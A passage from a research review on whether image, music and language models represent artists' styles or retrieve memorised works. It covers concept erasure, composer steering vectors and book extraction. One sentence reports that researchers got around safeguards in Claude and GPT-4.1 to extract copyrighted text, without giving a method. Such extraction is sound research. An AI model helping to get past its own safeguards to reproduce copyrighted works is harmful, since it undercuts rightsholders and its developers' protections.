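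CLIP compared each picture with the word "stars" and 80 unrelated words, such as names of household objects. The score is the share of pictures for which "stars" was the best match. People also checked the pictures, and their judgments agreed closely with the CLIP scores across several concepts and methods (a correlation of 0.905).

| Method | Pictures still in Van Gogh's style (%) | Score for stars |
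|---|---|---|
| No removal | 74.0 | 0.89 |
| ESD | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| AC | 2.4 | 0.90 |
| MACE | 5.6 | 0.05 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 0.31 |
| ReCARE | 0.0 | 0.90 |

MACE removes most of Van Gogh's style and nearly all of the stars. Despite this loss, the model scores slightly better on a standard measure of image quality after MACE than before. The researchers suggest that concepts that often occur together have overlapping representations in CLIP's text encoder, so an edit aimed at "Van Gogh" also affects "stars". This would be another case of a supposed style direction that also contains one of the artist's favourite subjects.

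ReCARE, the researchers' own method, avoids the loss by explicitly protecting such words. It uses CLIP to list words that match pictures in Van Gogh's style, discards those too close to his name or irrelevant to the pictures, and trains the model to respond to the rest as it did before. Stars still appear in the model's pictures, though general image quality gets slightly worse.

Because ReCARE trains the model to keep the stars, its success doesn't show that the original model represented them separately from the style. AC, an existing method, provides better evidence because it removed nearly all of the style and kept the stars without a protected list. The losses under MACE and STEREO were therefore at least partly caused by those methods. But these results cover only one subject associated with one painter, and stars are easy to name. A habit of composition or a preferred kind of light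 would be harder to protect, and harder to classify as style or subject.

### Removed, or only hidden from the classifier?

Suppressed styles can sometimes be recovered, so a model that no longer produces a style on request may still contain it. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, argue that the usual scores cannot detect this. In their view, the right comparison is with a reference model whose training never included the unwanted style. (Other researchers use unlearning to trace outputs to training works, which a later section covers.)

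When Cho and colleagues asked reference models for Van Gogh's style, the models consistently produced a different style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. This style stayed the same when the researchers repeated the training from other random starting points. ESD and another method, EDiff, scored 100% and 98% for removal on UnlearnCanvas, but their pictures had inconsistent styles or hardly any style, and did not resemble those of the reference models.

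To measure the difference, Cho and colleagues have each model generate outputs and compare how probable both models find them:

```
FADE = average of log(p_ref / p_unl) over the reference model's outputs
     + average of log(p_unl / p_ref) over the unlearned model's outputs
```

Suppose that when asked for Van Gogh, the reference model produces wavy pictures 90% of the time and plain ones 10% of the time, and the unlearned model does the reverse. A classifier that detects no Van Gogh in either kind of picture gives both models a perfect removal score. The FADE score between the two models is about 3.5, whereas two identical models would score 0. For diffusion models, the researchers estimate these probabilities from how well each model predicts the noise in a picture.

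By this measure, methods with nearly perfect ordinary scores did not match the reference model, and many left the model further from it than before unlearning. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that a model has forgotten an artist. It matters less for separability, because a model could respond to Van Gogh's name differently from the reference model and still draw every other style and subject correctly.

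The reference models may also contain some information about Van Gogh's style. The benchmark's own model started as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already been trained on pictures from the web. If the reference models started the same way, their wavy blue and brown pictures may partly reflect Van Gogh's real paintings.

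## Do music models represent composers?

Some music models write scores in ABC notation, which represents notes, bar lines and keys as ordinary text, so researchers can steer them with methods developed for language models. In *Composer Vector*, Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2026) computed one vector for each of eleven classical composers and added it to a model's activations while the model composed. They conclude that composer identity is "explicitly encoded in deep layers".

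They tested two models. *NotaGen* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of the same name on 1.6 million scores, then on 8,948 classical pieces by 152 composers. Each classical piece began with labels for its period, composer and instruments, such as "Baroque-Bach, Johann Sebastian-Keyboard". The other model, from *ChatMusician* (2024), is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on scores and texts about music. Only one of its six composing tasks names a composer, Bach.

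### One vector per composer

To choose a layer, Jiang and colleagues ran scores through each model and recorded the activation at the last token. At every layer, they trained a probe to predict the composer and measured how tightly each composer's pieces cluster, for example by counting how many of a piece's five nearest neighbours share its composer. They picked the layer that ranked first on the most measures, which was layer 19 in NotaGen and layer 29 in ChatMusician, both near the end of their networks. At NotaGen's layer 19, the probe predicted the right composer for 94% of test pieces.

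The vector for composer c is an average over N scores:

```
s_c = (1/N) Σ_i h(x_i, p_i)
```

Here p_i is a score, x_i is a text prompt that names the composer, and h is the activation at the last token of the two together. While the model writes a new piece, the researchers add the vector with strength α and then restore the activation's original length:

```
h′ = h + α s_c
h_new = h′ × ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖
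```

They skip bar lines and other formatting tokens so that steering doesn't break the notation. To blend composers, they add weighted vectors, such as 0.7 for Debussy and 0.3 for Mozart. As the balance shifts towards Debussy, a classifier's probability for Debussy rises and its probability for Mozart falls. The trends are weaker for pairs that include Rachmaninoff. A negative weight should suppress a composer, but the reported experiments use only positive weights.

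The classifier uses embeddings from CLaMP 3, a music retrieval model, and correctly identifies which of the eleven composers wrote a real piece 89% of the time. The table shows the classifier's probability for the target composer, in per cent, before and after steering.

| Composer in the prompt | Target | NotaGen | ChatMusician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | Mozart | 5.9 → 14.0 | 3.4 → 16.4 |
| Beethoven | Bach | 11.7 → 17.9 | 25.9 → 54.3 |
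| Schumann | Bach | 11.2 → 29.2 | 29.5 → 57.0 |
| Debussy | Beethoven | 33.7 → 52.2 | 1.4 → 20.8 |
| Schubert | Ravel | 6.6 → 14.4 | 1.2 → 14.6 |

The full results cover all 121 combinations of prompt and target. The target's probability rises in 106 of them (88%) for NotaGen and 92 (76%) for ChatMusician. The figures in the paper's text are higher, at 97.5% for NotaGen and 84.3% for ChatMusician.

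### Is the effect specific to the composer?

The target composer's probability can rise even if the music has not become more like that composer's. The eleven probabilities add up to 100%, so a vector that only made the music less like Chopin's would raise the probabilities of most of the other composers.

The full results allow a rough check of whether the vectors have different effects. If all eleven had the same effect, the eleven target probabilities after steering would add up to about 100% for any one prompt. The sums range from 125% to 177% across prompts for NotaGen, and from 138% to 166% for ChatMusician. So the vectors differ in the right direction, unless the researchers picked the best strength separately for each combination of prompt and vector, which would inflate the sums. The effect is small, since perfect steering would give 1,100%.

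In NotaGen, steering towards a composer is no stronger than naming the composer in the prompt. A composer named in the prompt gets an average probability of 14.8%. Steering towards a composer whom the prompt doesn't name raises that composer's average probability from 8.5% to 13.3%.

One reason may be that the vectors are plain averages. Unlike StyleVector, Jiang and colleagues subtract nothing from them, so each vector includes whatever all scores have in common. Suppose that activations contain two numbers. The first represents being a score, and the second represents sounding like Bach (positive) or Chopin (negative). Bach's vector might then be (10, 1) and Chopin's (10, −1).

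Adding half of Bach's vector to a Chopin-like piece at (10, −1) gives (15, −0.5), or roughly (10, −0.33) after rescaling. Adding half of the two composers' average, (10, 0), gives roughly (10, −0.67) after rescaling. Half of the movement away from Chopin in the first case therefore comes from what the two composers have in common. Subtracting the average from Bach's vector first would leave (0, 1), which contains only what distinguishes Bach.

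### The composer's name

The inputs used to compute each vector also name the composer. For Chopin, NotaGen's prompt is "%Romantic %Chopin, Frederic %Keyboard", and attention can carry all three labels to the last token, where the researchers record the activation. The vector might therefore have the same effect as typing "Chopin" into the prompt. This risk is serious in NotaGen because fine-tuning trained the model to compose according to these labels. The probe for British and Chinese research articles had a similar weakness.

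For ChatMusician, the name is a less likely explanation for the steering, because the model hardly responds to names. Without steering, the classifier gives the composer in the prompt an average probability of 4.9%, below the 9.1% expected from guessing among eleven composers. It gives music from a Schubert prompt a 71% probability of being Bach, but music from a Bach prompt only 15%. The steering therefore probably comes mostly from the scores themselves rather than from a trace of the name in a vector.

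Jiang and colleagues also found that NotaGen's activations cluster by composer when the input is a score without the text prompt. This is better evidence that the model can recognise a composer from the notes. However, ABC files can include a title and composer in their header, so a careful test would delete both.

### Period, instrument and the number of pieces

Bach is the only Baroque composer among the eleven, so the classifier never has to separate him from Handel or Vivaldi, and a vector for Baroque music in general would score well as a Bach vector. Haydn shares a period with Mozart and the early Beethoven, and his vector does worst. His probability after steering is never above 4.0% in NotaGen or 0.6% in ChatMusician. These low scores may also be due to the classifier, which rarely picks Haydn even for pieces NotaGen was prompted to write in his style.

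Pairs from the same period are more informative:

| Composer in the prompt | Target | NotaGen | ChatMusician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haydn | Mozart | 10.7 → 19.0 | 3.7 → 9.9 |
| Mozart | Haydn | 3.1 → 3.8 | 0.1 → 0.5 |
| Chopin | Schumann | 9.6 → 12.2 | 8.5 → 5.5 |
| Schumann | Chopin | 14.9 → 14.9 | 0.7 → 4.5 |
| Debussy | Ravel | 7.6 → 13.6 | 2.0 → 9.7 |
| Ravel | Debussy | 7.5 → 10.4 | 6.4 → 17.5 |

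Most of these probabilities rise, but a vector for French music around 1900 would raise the probabilities of both Debussy and Ravel. To rule out such a vector, we would need to know how Debussy's probability changes when the target is Ravel, but the results include only the target composer's probability.

Instrument is less of a problem than period in building the vectors, because the scores all come from ASAP, a collection of piano music, but it may still affect the results. The researchers generated chamber and orchestral pieces as well as keyboard ones, so a vector built from piano scores could push an orchestral piece towards piano writing, and the classifier might count that as a step towards Chopin.

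The number of scores per composer in ASAP is also very uneven. It has 59 scores by Bach and 57 by Beethoven, but six by Mozart, four each by Ravel and Rachmaninoff, and two by Debussy. An average over Debussy's two pieces reflects those particular pieces as much as it reflects the composer. Bach, Beethoven and Chopin account for 150 of the 216 scores by the eleven composers, so a probe could reach high overall accuracy while doing badly on the other eight.

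Better controls would take little effort. Researchers could build the vectors from scores alone, with no names in the prompt or header, and subtract the average of the composer's contemporaries. Comparing Haydn's piano sonatas with Mozart's would hold period, instrument and form roughly constant. To separate the effect of the name from that of the notes, they could also pair Mozart's name with Haydn's scores and check which composer the steered music resembles.

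Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control*, show how to separate two vectors that overlap. They steered pitch and note length in the Multitrack Music Transformer, another model that writes scores. High passages in its training data tend to have short notes, and the two vectors had an average absolute cosine of 0.49, rising to 0.81 at one layer. The researchers removed the overlap by subtracting from the length vector its component along the pitch vector:

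```
v_length⊥ = v_length − (v_length · v_pitch / ‖v_pitch‖²) v_pitch
```

This raised the rate of successful joint steering from 85.2% to 88.5%. The same subtraction could remove a "Baroque" direction from Bach's vector. If steering with the remaining vector still made music more like Bach's than Handel's, that would be much stronger evidence that the model represents Bach.

### What sparse autoencoders find in MusicGen

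Other music models produce audio directly. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained SAEs on MusicGen, a Meta model that generates sound in slices of about 20 milliseconds. They ran about 160,000 short clips through two sizes of the model. To label each feature, they used a multimodal language model and ready-made audio classifiers on the ten clips that activated it most.

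Many features match familiar categories, such as taiko drums, hardstyle techno and rock guitar solos. Others are consistent but have no standard name, such as one that responds to a single sustained note on any instrument and another that responds to wavering bell-like tones. In a steering test with the prompt "Simple melody", 15–35% of the features, depending on the SAE, moved the output closer to the clips that activated them most. Ten listeners then compared clips for the 50 most steerable features. They matched the steered clip to the target 66 times out of 100, compared with 17 times each for an unsteered clip and one steered in a random direction.

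Singh and colleagues report no feature for an artist. But their method would probably have missed one, because they discarded every feature active in fewer than 1% of tracks, and few artists account for that much of a collection. The labels also came from tools designed to detect genre, instrument, mood and production technique. One of their features responds to Baroque harpsichord music and to similar string writing. A Bach vector in this model might consist largely of that feature, in which case it would represent a period and an instrument rather than Bach himself.

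A model might not represent a composer's habit as a single feature. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, studied two models that analyse music but don't generate it. They trained matching SAEs on recordings shifted up by one semitone at a time and found that "major chord" was a ring of twelve features, one for each root note. If music generators work the same way, one of Chopin's favourite cadences could be split across twelve features, one for each key, and someone looking for a single Chopin feature would find only fragments.

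Harmony is also hard to steer. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2025) added directions for music-theory concepts to MusicGen. Increasing the steering strength raised the share of clips in which a probe detected the requested note from 23% to 82%. For chord progressions, the share rose only from 7% to 11%, and chance is 5%. Progressions are probably closer than single notes to what distinguishes one composer from another.

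Artists' names affect MusicGen's output. In *The Name-Free Gap*, Nagarajan and Dong (2025) prompted its smallest version for music like that of the singer Billie Eilish and the pianist Ludovico Einaudi. On most measures, using the name brought the music closest to the artist's recordings, but descriptions such as "breathy lead timbre" and "sub-bass pulses" had much of the same effect. We would expect this if a name mainly sets the values of shared traits, as in a style profile. However, the study covers only two artists and doesn't examine the model's activations.

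### Audio diffusion models and the words of a song

In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that control musical concepts in three audio diffusion models. They generated music from one prompt but gave a single cross-attention layer the keys and values from another prompt, for example one with "violin" in place of "trumpet". In ACE-Step, two of the 24 layers had most of the effect, and the same two mattered for vocals, tempo, mood, instruments and genres. The tests included no named artists. An artist's name might well affect the music through the same two layers, but as with image models, that wouldn't show that each artist has a separate representation.

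The closest result to an artist-level finding comes from ACE-Step 1.5, a later version of that model, which turns lyrics into songs. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave it the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, with no names or style descriptions, and disguised any mention of an artist's own name. They then trained probes to identify the artist at different points. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

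| What the probe used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word counts from the lyrics | 0.085 |
| Word embeddings entering the lyric encoder | 0.153 |
| Output of the lyric encoder | 0.344 |
| Keys and values in cross-attention | 0.292 |
| Generated audio | 0.109 |
| The artists' original recordings | 0.449 |

Genre alone doesn't explain this result. Among 20 artists of the same genre, the encoder probe's accuracy ranged from 34% for country to 59% for hip-hop, compared with 5% for guessing. For generated audio, the range was 13–21%.

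These controls are better than those for the composer vectors, but the probe may be detecting how a lyricist uses words rather than a musical style. A lyricist's favourite subjects could also contribute to the probe's accuracy. Vohra and colleagues argue that the model acquired the information in training, because accuracy more than doubles inside the encoder. However, averaged word embeddings ignore word order, and any good text encoder might identify a lyricist better than they do. Running the same lyrics through a language model with no training on music would help settle this.

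The result for generated audio is harder to dismiss, since the embedding model that the probe relied on received the lyrics only as singing, never as text. But every song was three minutes long, so wordy lyrics would tend to be sung faster, and a probe could use that to identify the artist without any trace of the artist's usual sound. The researchers didn't intervene on the activations. They could give the model new lyrics, add the difference between the activations for two artists of the same genre, and check whether the music moves towards the intended artist.

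## Do style representations show that models recombine or that they retrieve?

In copyright lawsuits, authors have called language models giant copying machines, and companies have replied that the models contain only statistical correlations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues think both sides oversimplify (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). Research on style has a similar dispute about whether a model that writes like Virginia Woolf combines habits learned from all her books or reproduces stored pieces of a few.

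### What each account predicts

The argument for recombination is that a model can't memorise all of a large training set, so for most works it has to learn what they share. Traits such as long sentences or thick brushwork help it predict thousands of works, and an artist's name can set the strength of each trait. If so, a style should vary in strength, mix with other styles, and carry over to subjects the artist never treated. Several earlier results fit this account: the overlapping style profiles of Cézanne and Renoir, the blends of Debussy and Mozart, and SAeUron's partial removal of unseen styles through features that other styles also used.

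The argument for retrieval starts with the repetition of famous works in training data. The web has many reproductions of *The Starry Night*, often with Van Gogh's name in the caption, but few of a minor still life from his Paris years. A model can therefore often predict well by storing the famous picture and producing it in response to his name. If models do this, researchers should find internal units tied to particular works, and outputs should tend to resemble the famous ones whatever subject is requested.

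One model can both retrieve and recombine, since a network could store Woolf's most quoted sentences and also learn her punctuation. Graded blends are therefore weaker evidence of recombination than they seem. Suppose 100 generated pieces have an average 30% probability of being by Debussy. Every piece might sound slightly like Debussy, or 30 might quote him at length while the other 70 are unaffected.

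### Why a style direction fits both accounts

We can write the output of many transformer layers roughly as:

```
y = Σ_i g(k_i · h) v_i
```

Neuron i takes the dot product of the activation h with its own vector k_i, and a function g turns the result into a strength. The neuron then adds its output vector v_i, scaled by that strength. Adding a steering vector s to h changes the dot product by k_i · s.

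A vector for Woolf could therefore pass every test of a represented style whether the neurons it activates raise the probability of semicolons or of the next words of *Mrs Dalloway*. We can learn from the vector what activates these neurons but not what they add, so we need other evidence about what the model has stored.

### How much of a book a model can hold

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight language models, which anyone can download, on 200 books. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

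```
p = Π_t p(token_t | earlier tokens)
```

Such products are usually tiny. Even if a model gives every token a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 87% per token. As a check, they tested books published after the models were trained. No passage came near the threshold, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

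The table shows how much of a book lies in passages a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey.

| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
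| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Llama 3.1 70B also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 books in its training data. For most of the 200 books tested, it had memorised less than 2% of the text.

The answer may therefore differ between authors within one model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a steering vector for J. K. Rowling could draw on an entire stored novel, while one for Kadrey would have little stored text to use. A convincing imitation of Kadrey would therefore be much better evidence of recombination than one of Rowling.

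Commercial models can hold whole books too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, and they used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Most of their attempts on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less of the text.

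### When the author's name helps to retrieve the text

A model asked to write in an author's style can also reproduce the author's actual sentences. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into passages in a named author's style. They then tested the models on summaries of other books, with 100 attempts per passage, and measured how much of each book the outputs reproduced word for word in runs of at least five words.

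Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of a book this way, with no run longer than 26 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced an average of 48.5% of a book by another author. Models fine-tuned on an author's other books reproduced an average of 35.2% of a book by that author. The two averages come from different sets of books, but they give no sign that the models needed to learn an author's style to reproduce the text.

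Models fine-tuned on Woolf's novels reproduced about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as models fine-tuned on Murakami did. Models fine-tuned on synthetic stories reproduced very little. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on real books reactivates text the models had already stored.

The averages include many short matches. In the tests on other authors, runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the matching text, and runs of 50 or more made up 5.6%. For a few books, though, the copying is clear. In Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, for example, runs of 50 words or more covered 69% of the book.

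Liu and colleagues propose that models store passages by association, with the author's identity and the plot as keys. For example, 23 prompts about different parts of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* all produced the same passage. A steering vector for an author might supply part of that key. If so, steering with it could produce original pastiche on a new subject but stored text when the subject resembles one of the author's plots.

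A lack of copying in ordinary use is also weak evidence that a model has memorised nothing. The instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced very little of the books that its base version had memorised, but after fine-tuning on Murakami, the model reproduced most of that text.

### Stored pictures, and a room with changing art

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues carried out the best-known search for memorised training images. According to Sharma and Martiniani's *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), Carlini's team took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and had Stable Diffusion generate 500 pictures for each. In the resulting 175 million pictures, they confirmed copies of 94 training images by a strict measure and 109 by eye. The strict count is about one for every 3,700 captions, even among the images most likely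 to be memorised. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) notes that extraction succeeds more often for images with more duplicates.

Sharma and Martiniani found stored images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using captions. They repeatedly added noise to a picture and had the model remove it, then watched where the process settled. One run that began with an unrelated photograph settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, and later on a white couch below some paintings. A reverse image search found nearly the same rooms on shopping sites, where sellers paste different artworks into one stock interior.

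The model rebuilt the room from almost pure noise each time, but the art on the wall changed. A single picture can evidently combine a stored layout with variable content. Captions of such product pictures tend to describe the artwork and not the room, so a model could also learn to associate an artwork with a stored interior.

### Do particular neurons hold particular pictures?

In *Finding NeMo* (2024), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues looked for the neurons behind such copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used 500 prompts that make the model reproduce a training image, either exactly or as a template with varying details. For these prompts, the model starts towards the same picture whatever the initial noise, so they measured memorisation by how similar the first denoising step was across ten initial noise samples.

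Their method, NeMo, switches off neurons with unusually strong activations until this similarity falls to a normal level. It then switches them back on one at a time and keeps in its final set only those whose return restores the copying. The search covered the cross-attention value layers in the UNet's down blocks and middle block.

NeMo found a median of 4 neurons for an exact copy and 21 for a template. For 28 of the exact copies, it found just one. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the similarity between the output and the original from 0.83 to 0.09 for exact copies, whereas switching off random neurons lowered it only to 0.80.

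These look like the units we would expect to find if models retrieve, but some of them are involved in copying many pictures. One neuron was involved in copies of several podcast covers and another in copies of pictures of people, and together they accounted for 17% of the exact copies. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying, which other parts of the network then carry out.

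A later study by some of the same researchers, *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), supports that distinction. The researchers removed the neurons NeMo had selected, then searched for other text embeddings that would make the model reproduce the images. They did the same with Wanda, a method that removes individual weights. The table gives the share of images the model could still copy.

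| Images and treatment | Original prompt | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, neurons removed by NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised, weights removed by Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Not memorised | 0% | 0% |

The last row matters because a long enough search can make the model draw almost any picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues stopped their search after 50 steps, and found that producing an arbitrary image takes more than 500.

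For one memorised picture, the researchers started the search from 100 random points and found 100 widely scattered embeddings that all reproduced it. The activations from these embeddings differed about as much as those from prompts that reproduce different pictures. They conclude that memorisation isn't confined to a few weights. This contradicts *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024), which had placed all memorised images in one compact subspace.

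The style-removal method ESD did no better, leaving 98% of the memorised images recoverable. Adjusting all the weights against many different triggers reduced that share to 2%.

In November 2026, Lian, Cai and colleagues again argued that memorisation has a local cause, in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*. They compared each head's attention with and without the prompt. For memorised prompts, the attention of a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers changed far more than that of the rest. Suppressing the three heads that changed most in each of these layers greatly reduced copying, while suppressing the three that changed least had almost no effect.

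Both results can be true if a few heads carry the signal from a known prompt to a picture stored across much of the network. Lian and colleagues tested prompts already known to cause copying, and the embeddings that Kowalczuk and colleagues found may not depend on the same heads.

An artist's name may also affect style mainly through one set of layers, while a memorised caption triggers a copy through another. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that the value layers in the up blocks barely affect copying, but LocoGen and *StyleProtect* located the effect of artists' names on style in the first up block with cross-attention, in a model with the same architecture. The studies used different prompts and methods, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is one of the better signs that the two processes coexist in an image model.

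All this evidence comes from old models. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that developers now remove more duplicates from training data, and that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts.

### Van Gogh's skies

Pictures from newer image models still tend to resemble famous works. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Starry Night*, gave four of these models 1,000 neutral scene descriptions with Van Gogh's name. About 55% of the pictures had a swirling sky like that of *The Starry Night*, about 52% had a saturated blue and yellow palette, and about 17% had unrequested cypresses. For the Chinese ink painter Qi Baishi, about 45% of the pictures had generic mountains, pines or mist, and about 23% had unrequested calligraphy.

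A second audit in the same paper found swirling skies in only 14–27% of pictures from the same four models. It used 358 other prompts, and the models may have had instructions not to substitute subjects, which would explain part of the difference. Closed commercial models did worse than these four. For example, 77% of GPT-Image-2's pictures had at least one of the stock elements.

The second audit allows a rough check on whether the elements come from one stored picture. *The Starry Night* has a swirling sky, a cypress, thick paint, and a palette of blue and yellow. If the models were retrieving that painting, these four elements should appear together, and the share of pictures with at least one would be close to the rate of the most common element. If they appear independently at rates r₁ to r₄, the share is:

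```
1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)
```

The first four columns of figures and the last are from the audit, and the remaining column applies the formula. All are percentages.

| Model | Sky | Palette | Thick paint | Cypresses | At least one, if independent | At least one, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 27.1 | 8.4 | 24.6 | 9.2 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 12.6 | 31.8 | 7.5 | 52.6 | 51.7 |
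| LongCat | 19.6 | 8.4 | 30.7 | 8.1 | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| Hunyuan | 17.9 | 4.8 | 30.2 | 8.7 | 50.1 | 48.0 |

The observed shares are close to what independence predicts and far above 27–32%, the rates of the most common elements. These models seem to add Van Gogh's stock elements separately, which is hard to explain if they are reproducing the whole painting. Some pairs of elements, such as the sky and the cypresses, could still tend to appear together despite these totals.

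However, an image of a swirling sky over a subway platform may be partly retrieved. If the model learned that sky almost entirely from one heavily reproduced painting, it is putting a stored piece of that painting in a new setting.

The drift may also come more from the name than from how the network represents the artist. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* reports that prompts with an artist's name tend to reproduce the textures and compositions of a few iconic works. But when the researchers ran 500 paintings each by Van Gogh and Monet through the network, the activations at the narrowest point of the UNet formed two separate clusters, even with added noise. Differences in subject matter could explain some of the separation. Still, the network appears to distinguish the painters across hundreds of works, even though prompts with their names tend to draw on only a few.

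### Pictures as mosaics of training patches

Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli's *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) explains how a model could make new pictures entirely out of old pieces. Their starting point is that a diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly would only reproduce its training images. For a noisy picture x with noise level s, the best possible guess at the clean picture is a weighted average of the training images x_i:

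```
x̂ = Σ_i w_i x_i,   with w_i proportional to exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2s²)
```

As the noise decreases, the closest training image gets nearly all the weight. Real models avoid this outcome, according to Kamb and Ganguli, partly because a convolutional network computes each pixel from only a small neighbourhood around it. It therefore compares patches instead of whole pictures, and different training images can get the most weight in different places. The network also applies the same computation at every position, so a patch from one corner of a training image can appear in the middle of a new picture.

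Suppose there are two training images, each with a left and a right half. One is all black, (0, 0), and the other is all white, (1, 1). The noisy picture is (0.2, 0.9) and s is 0.2. If the network compares whole pictures, the noisy picture is closer to the white image, which gets about 92% of the weight, and this share approaches 100% as the noise falls. If the network compares each half separately, the left half matches black and the right half matches white, both with more than 99% of the weight. The result is then close to (0, 1), which is not in the training set.

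Kamb and Ganguli turned this idea into formulas that need no training and compared the formulas' predictions with images that real convolutional networks generated from the same noise. On several collections of small images, the predictions typically explained about 90% or more of the variance. For a network that also had attention layers, they explained about 77%. Attention connects distant parts of an image, which probably helps the model produce coherent objects instead of a patchwork.

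Whether a patch mosaic counts as recombination depends on how many works supply each patch. If one painting has nearly all the weight, the model is retrieving a fragment of that painting. When thousands of paintings contain nearly the same patch of blue, no particular work is the source. We could measure this with the effective number of sources:

```
N = 1 / Σ_i w_i²
```

If one work has a weight of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, N is about 1.06. If 100 works contribute equally, N is 100.

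The answer also depends on patch size. A few pixels of paint texture could come from hundreds of Van Gogh's pictures, but a patch large enough to contain a whole swirl probably comes from very few. The same output could then count as recombination in its brushwork and retrieval in its sky.

Kamb and Ganguli studied small models without text prompts, so their theory does not directly apply to prompts that name artists. It does show that a system with no learned traits can produce a new picture, so producing one does not prove that a model has learned abstract traits.

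### How copying inflates style scores

Copying also distorts measurements of style. In the experiments on steering by aspects of style, Tran and colleagues included a simple baseline in which they prompted the model to imitate example posts. The table gives their results for Reddit comments with Llama. The style score comes from LUAR, an authorship embedding model, and the overlap is the ROUGE-L score between the output and the example posts.

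| Method | Style score | Overlap with examples | Meaning kept from source | Length relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 0.849 | 0.591 | 0.293 | 23.45 |
| Aspect steering | 0.656 | 0.039 | 0.681 | 0.88 |

Simple prompting scores far higher on style, but its outputs are on average 23 times as long as the comments they were supposed to rewrite and keep little of their meaning. The model is evidently repeating much of the example text, so Tran and colleagues discount the scores. The same happened with tweets, where the overlap was 0.406 for prompting and 0.037 for steering, and with longer posts, where it was 0.570 for prompting and 0.114 for steering.

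Any score that compares an output with a person's real works can be high simply because the output copies one of them. An exact copy of *The Starry Night* should get an excellent Van Gogh score from CLIP or CSD, and a composer classifier would probably attribute a long quotation from Mozart to him.

The low overlap with steering is good evidence that a model can imitate ordinary people without repeating the examples of their writing. The steering vector averages over all the tokens of a text, so it contains little of the text's word order. For a famous author, though, the model's weights may contain the books. A steered imitation of Woolf could share no phrases with the five passages used to build the vector and still include sentences from her other novels.

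### A test that measures style and copying together

A better experiment would change a style feature and search for near-copies in the same outputs. For text, it could work like this:

1. Choose a model whose training data researchers can search, and several authors whom it imitates equally well but whose books it has memorised to different degrees.
2. For each author, generate texts on subjects the author never wrote about, with the style feature unchanged, strengthened and ablated. Also have the model continue real passages from the author's books in all three conditions.
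3. Search the whole training set for near-copies of each output, including works by imitators and critics.
4. Delete the matching passages and score the style of what remains.

Suppose strengthening the feature raises the style score from 0.20 to 0.60. If the score is still 0.55 without the copied passages, copying explains at most about an eighth of the gain. If it drops to 0.25, most of the gain came with the copied text. As a control, the researchers should also delete random passages of the same length, since shorter texts may score lower anyway.

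Ablation adds a second comparison. If ablating the feature removes the style from texts on new subjects but the model still continues *Mrs Dalloway* word for word, the model doesn't need the feature to reproduce that stored text. If the model loses both abilities, the feature may be part of what it uses to retrieve the text. The text may still be stored even then, since Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered nearly all the images that had seemed to disappear. Researchers would need to try other prompts, and perhaps fine-tuning, before concluding that the text is gone.

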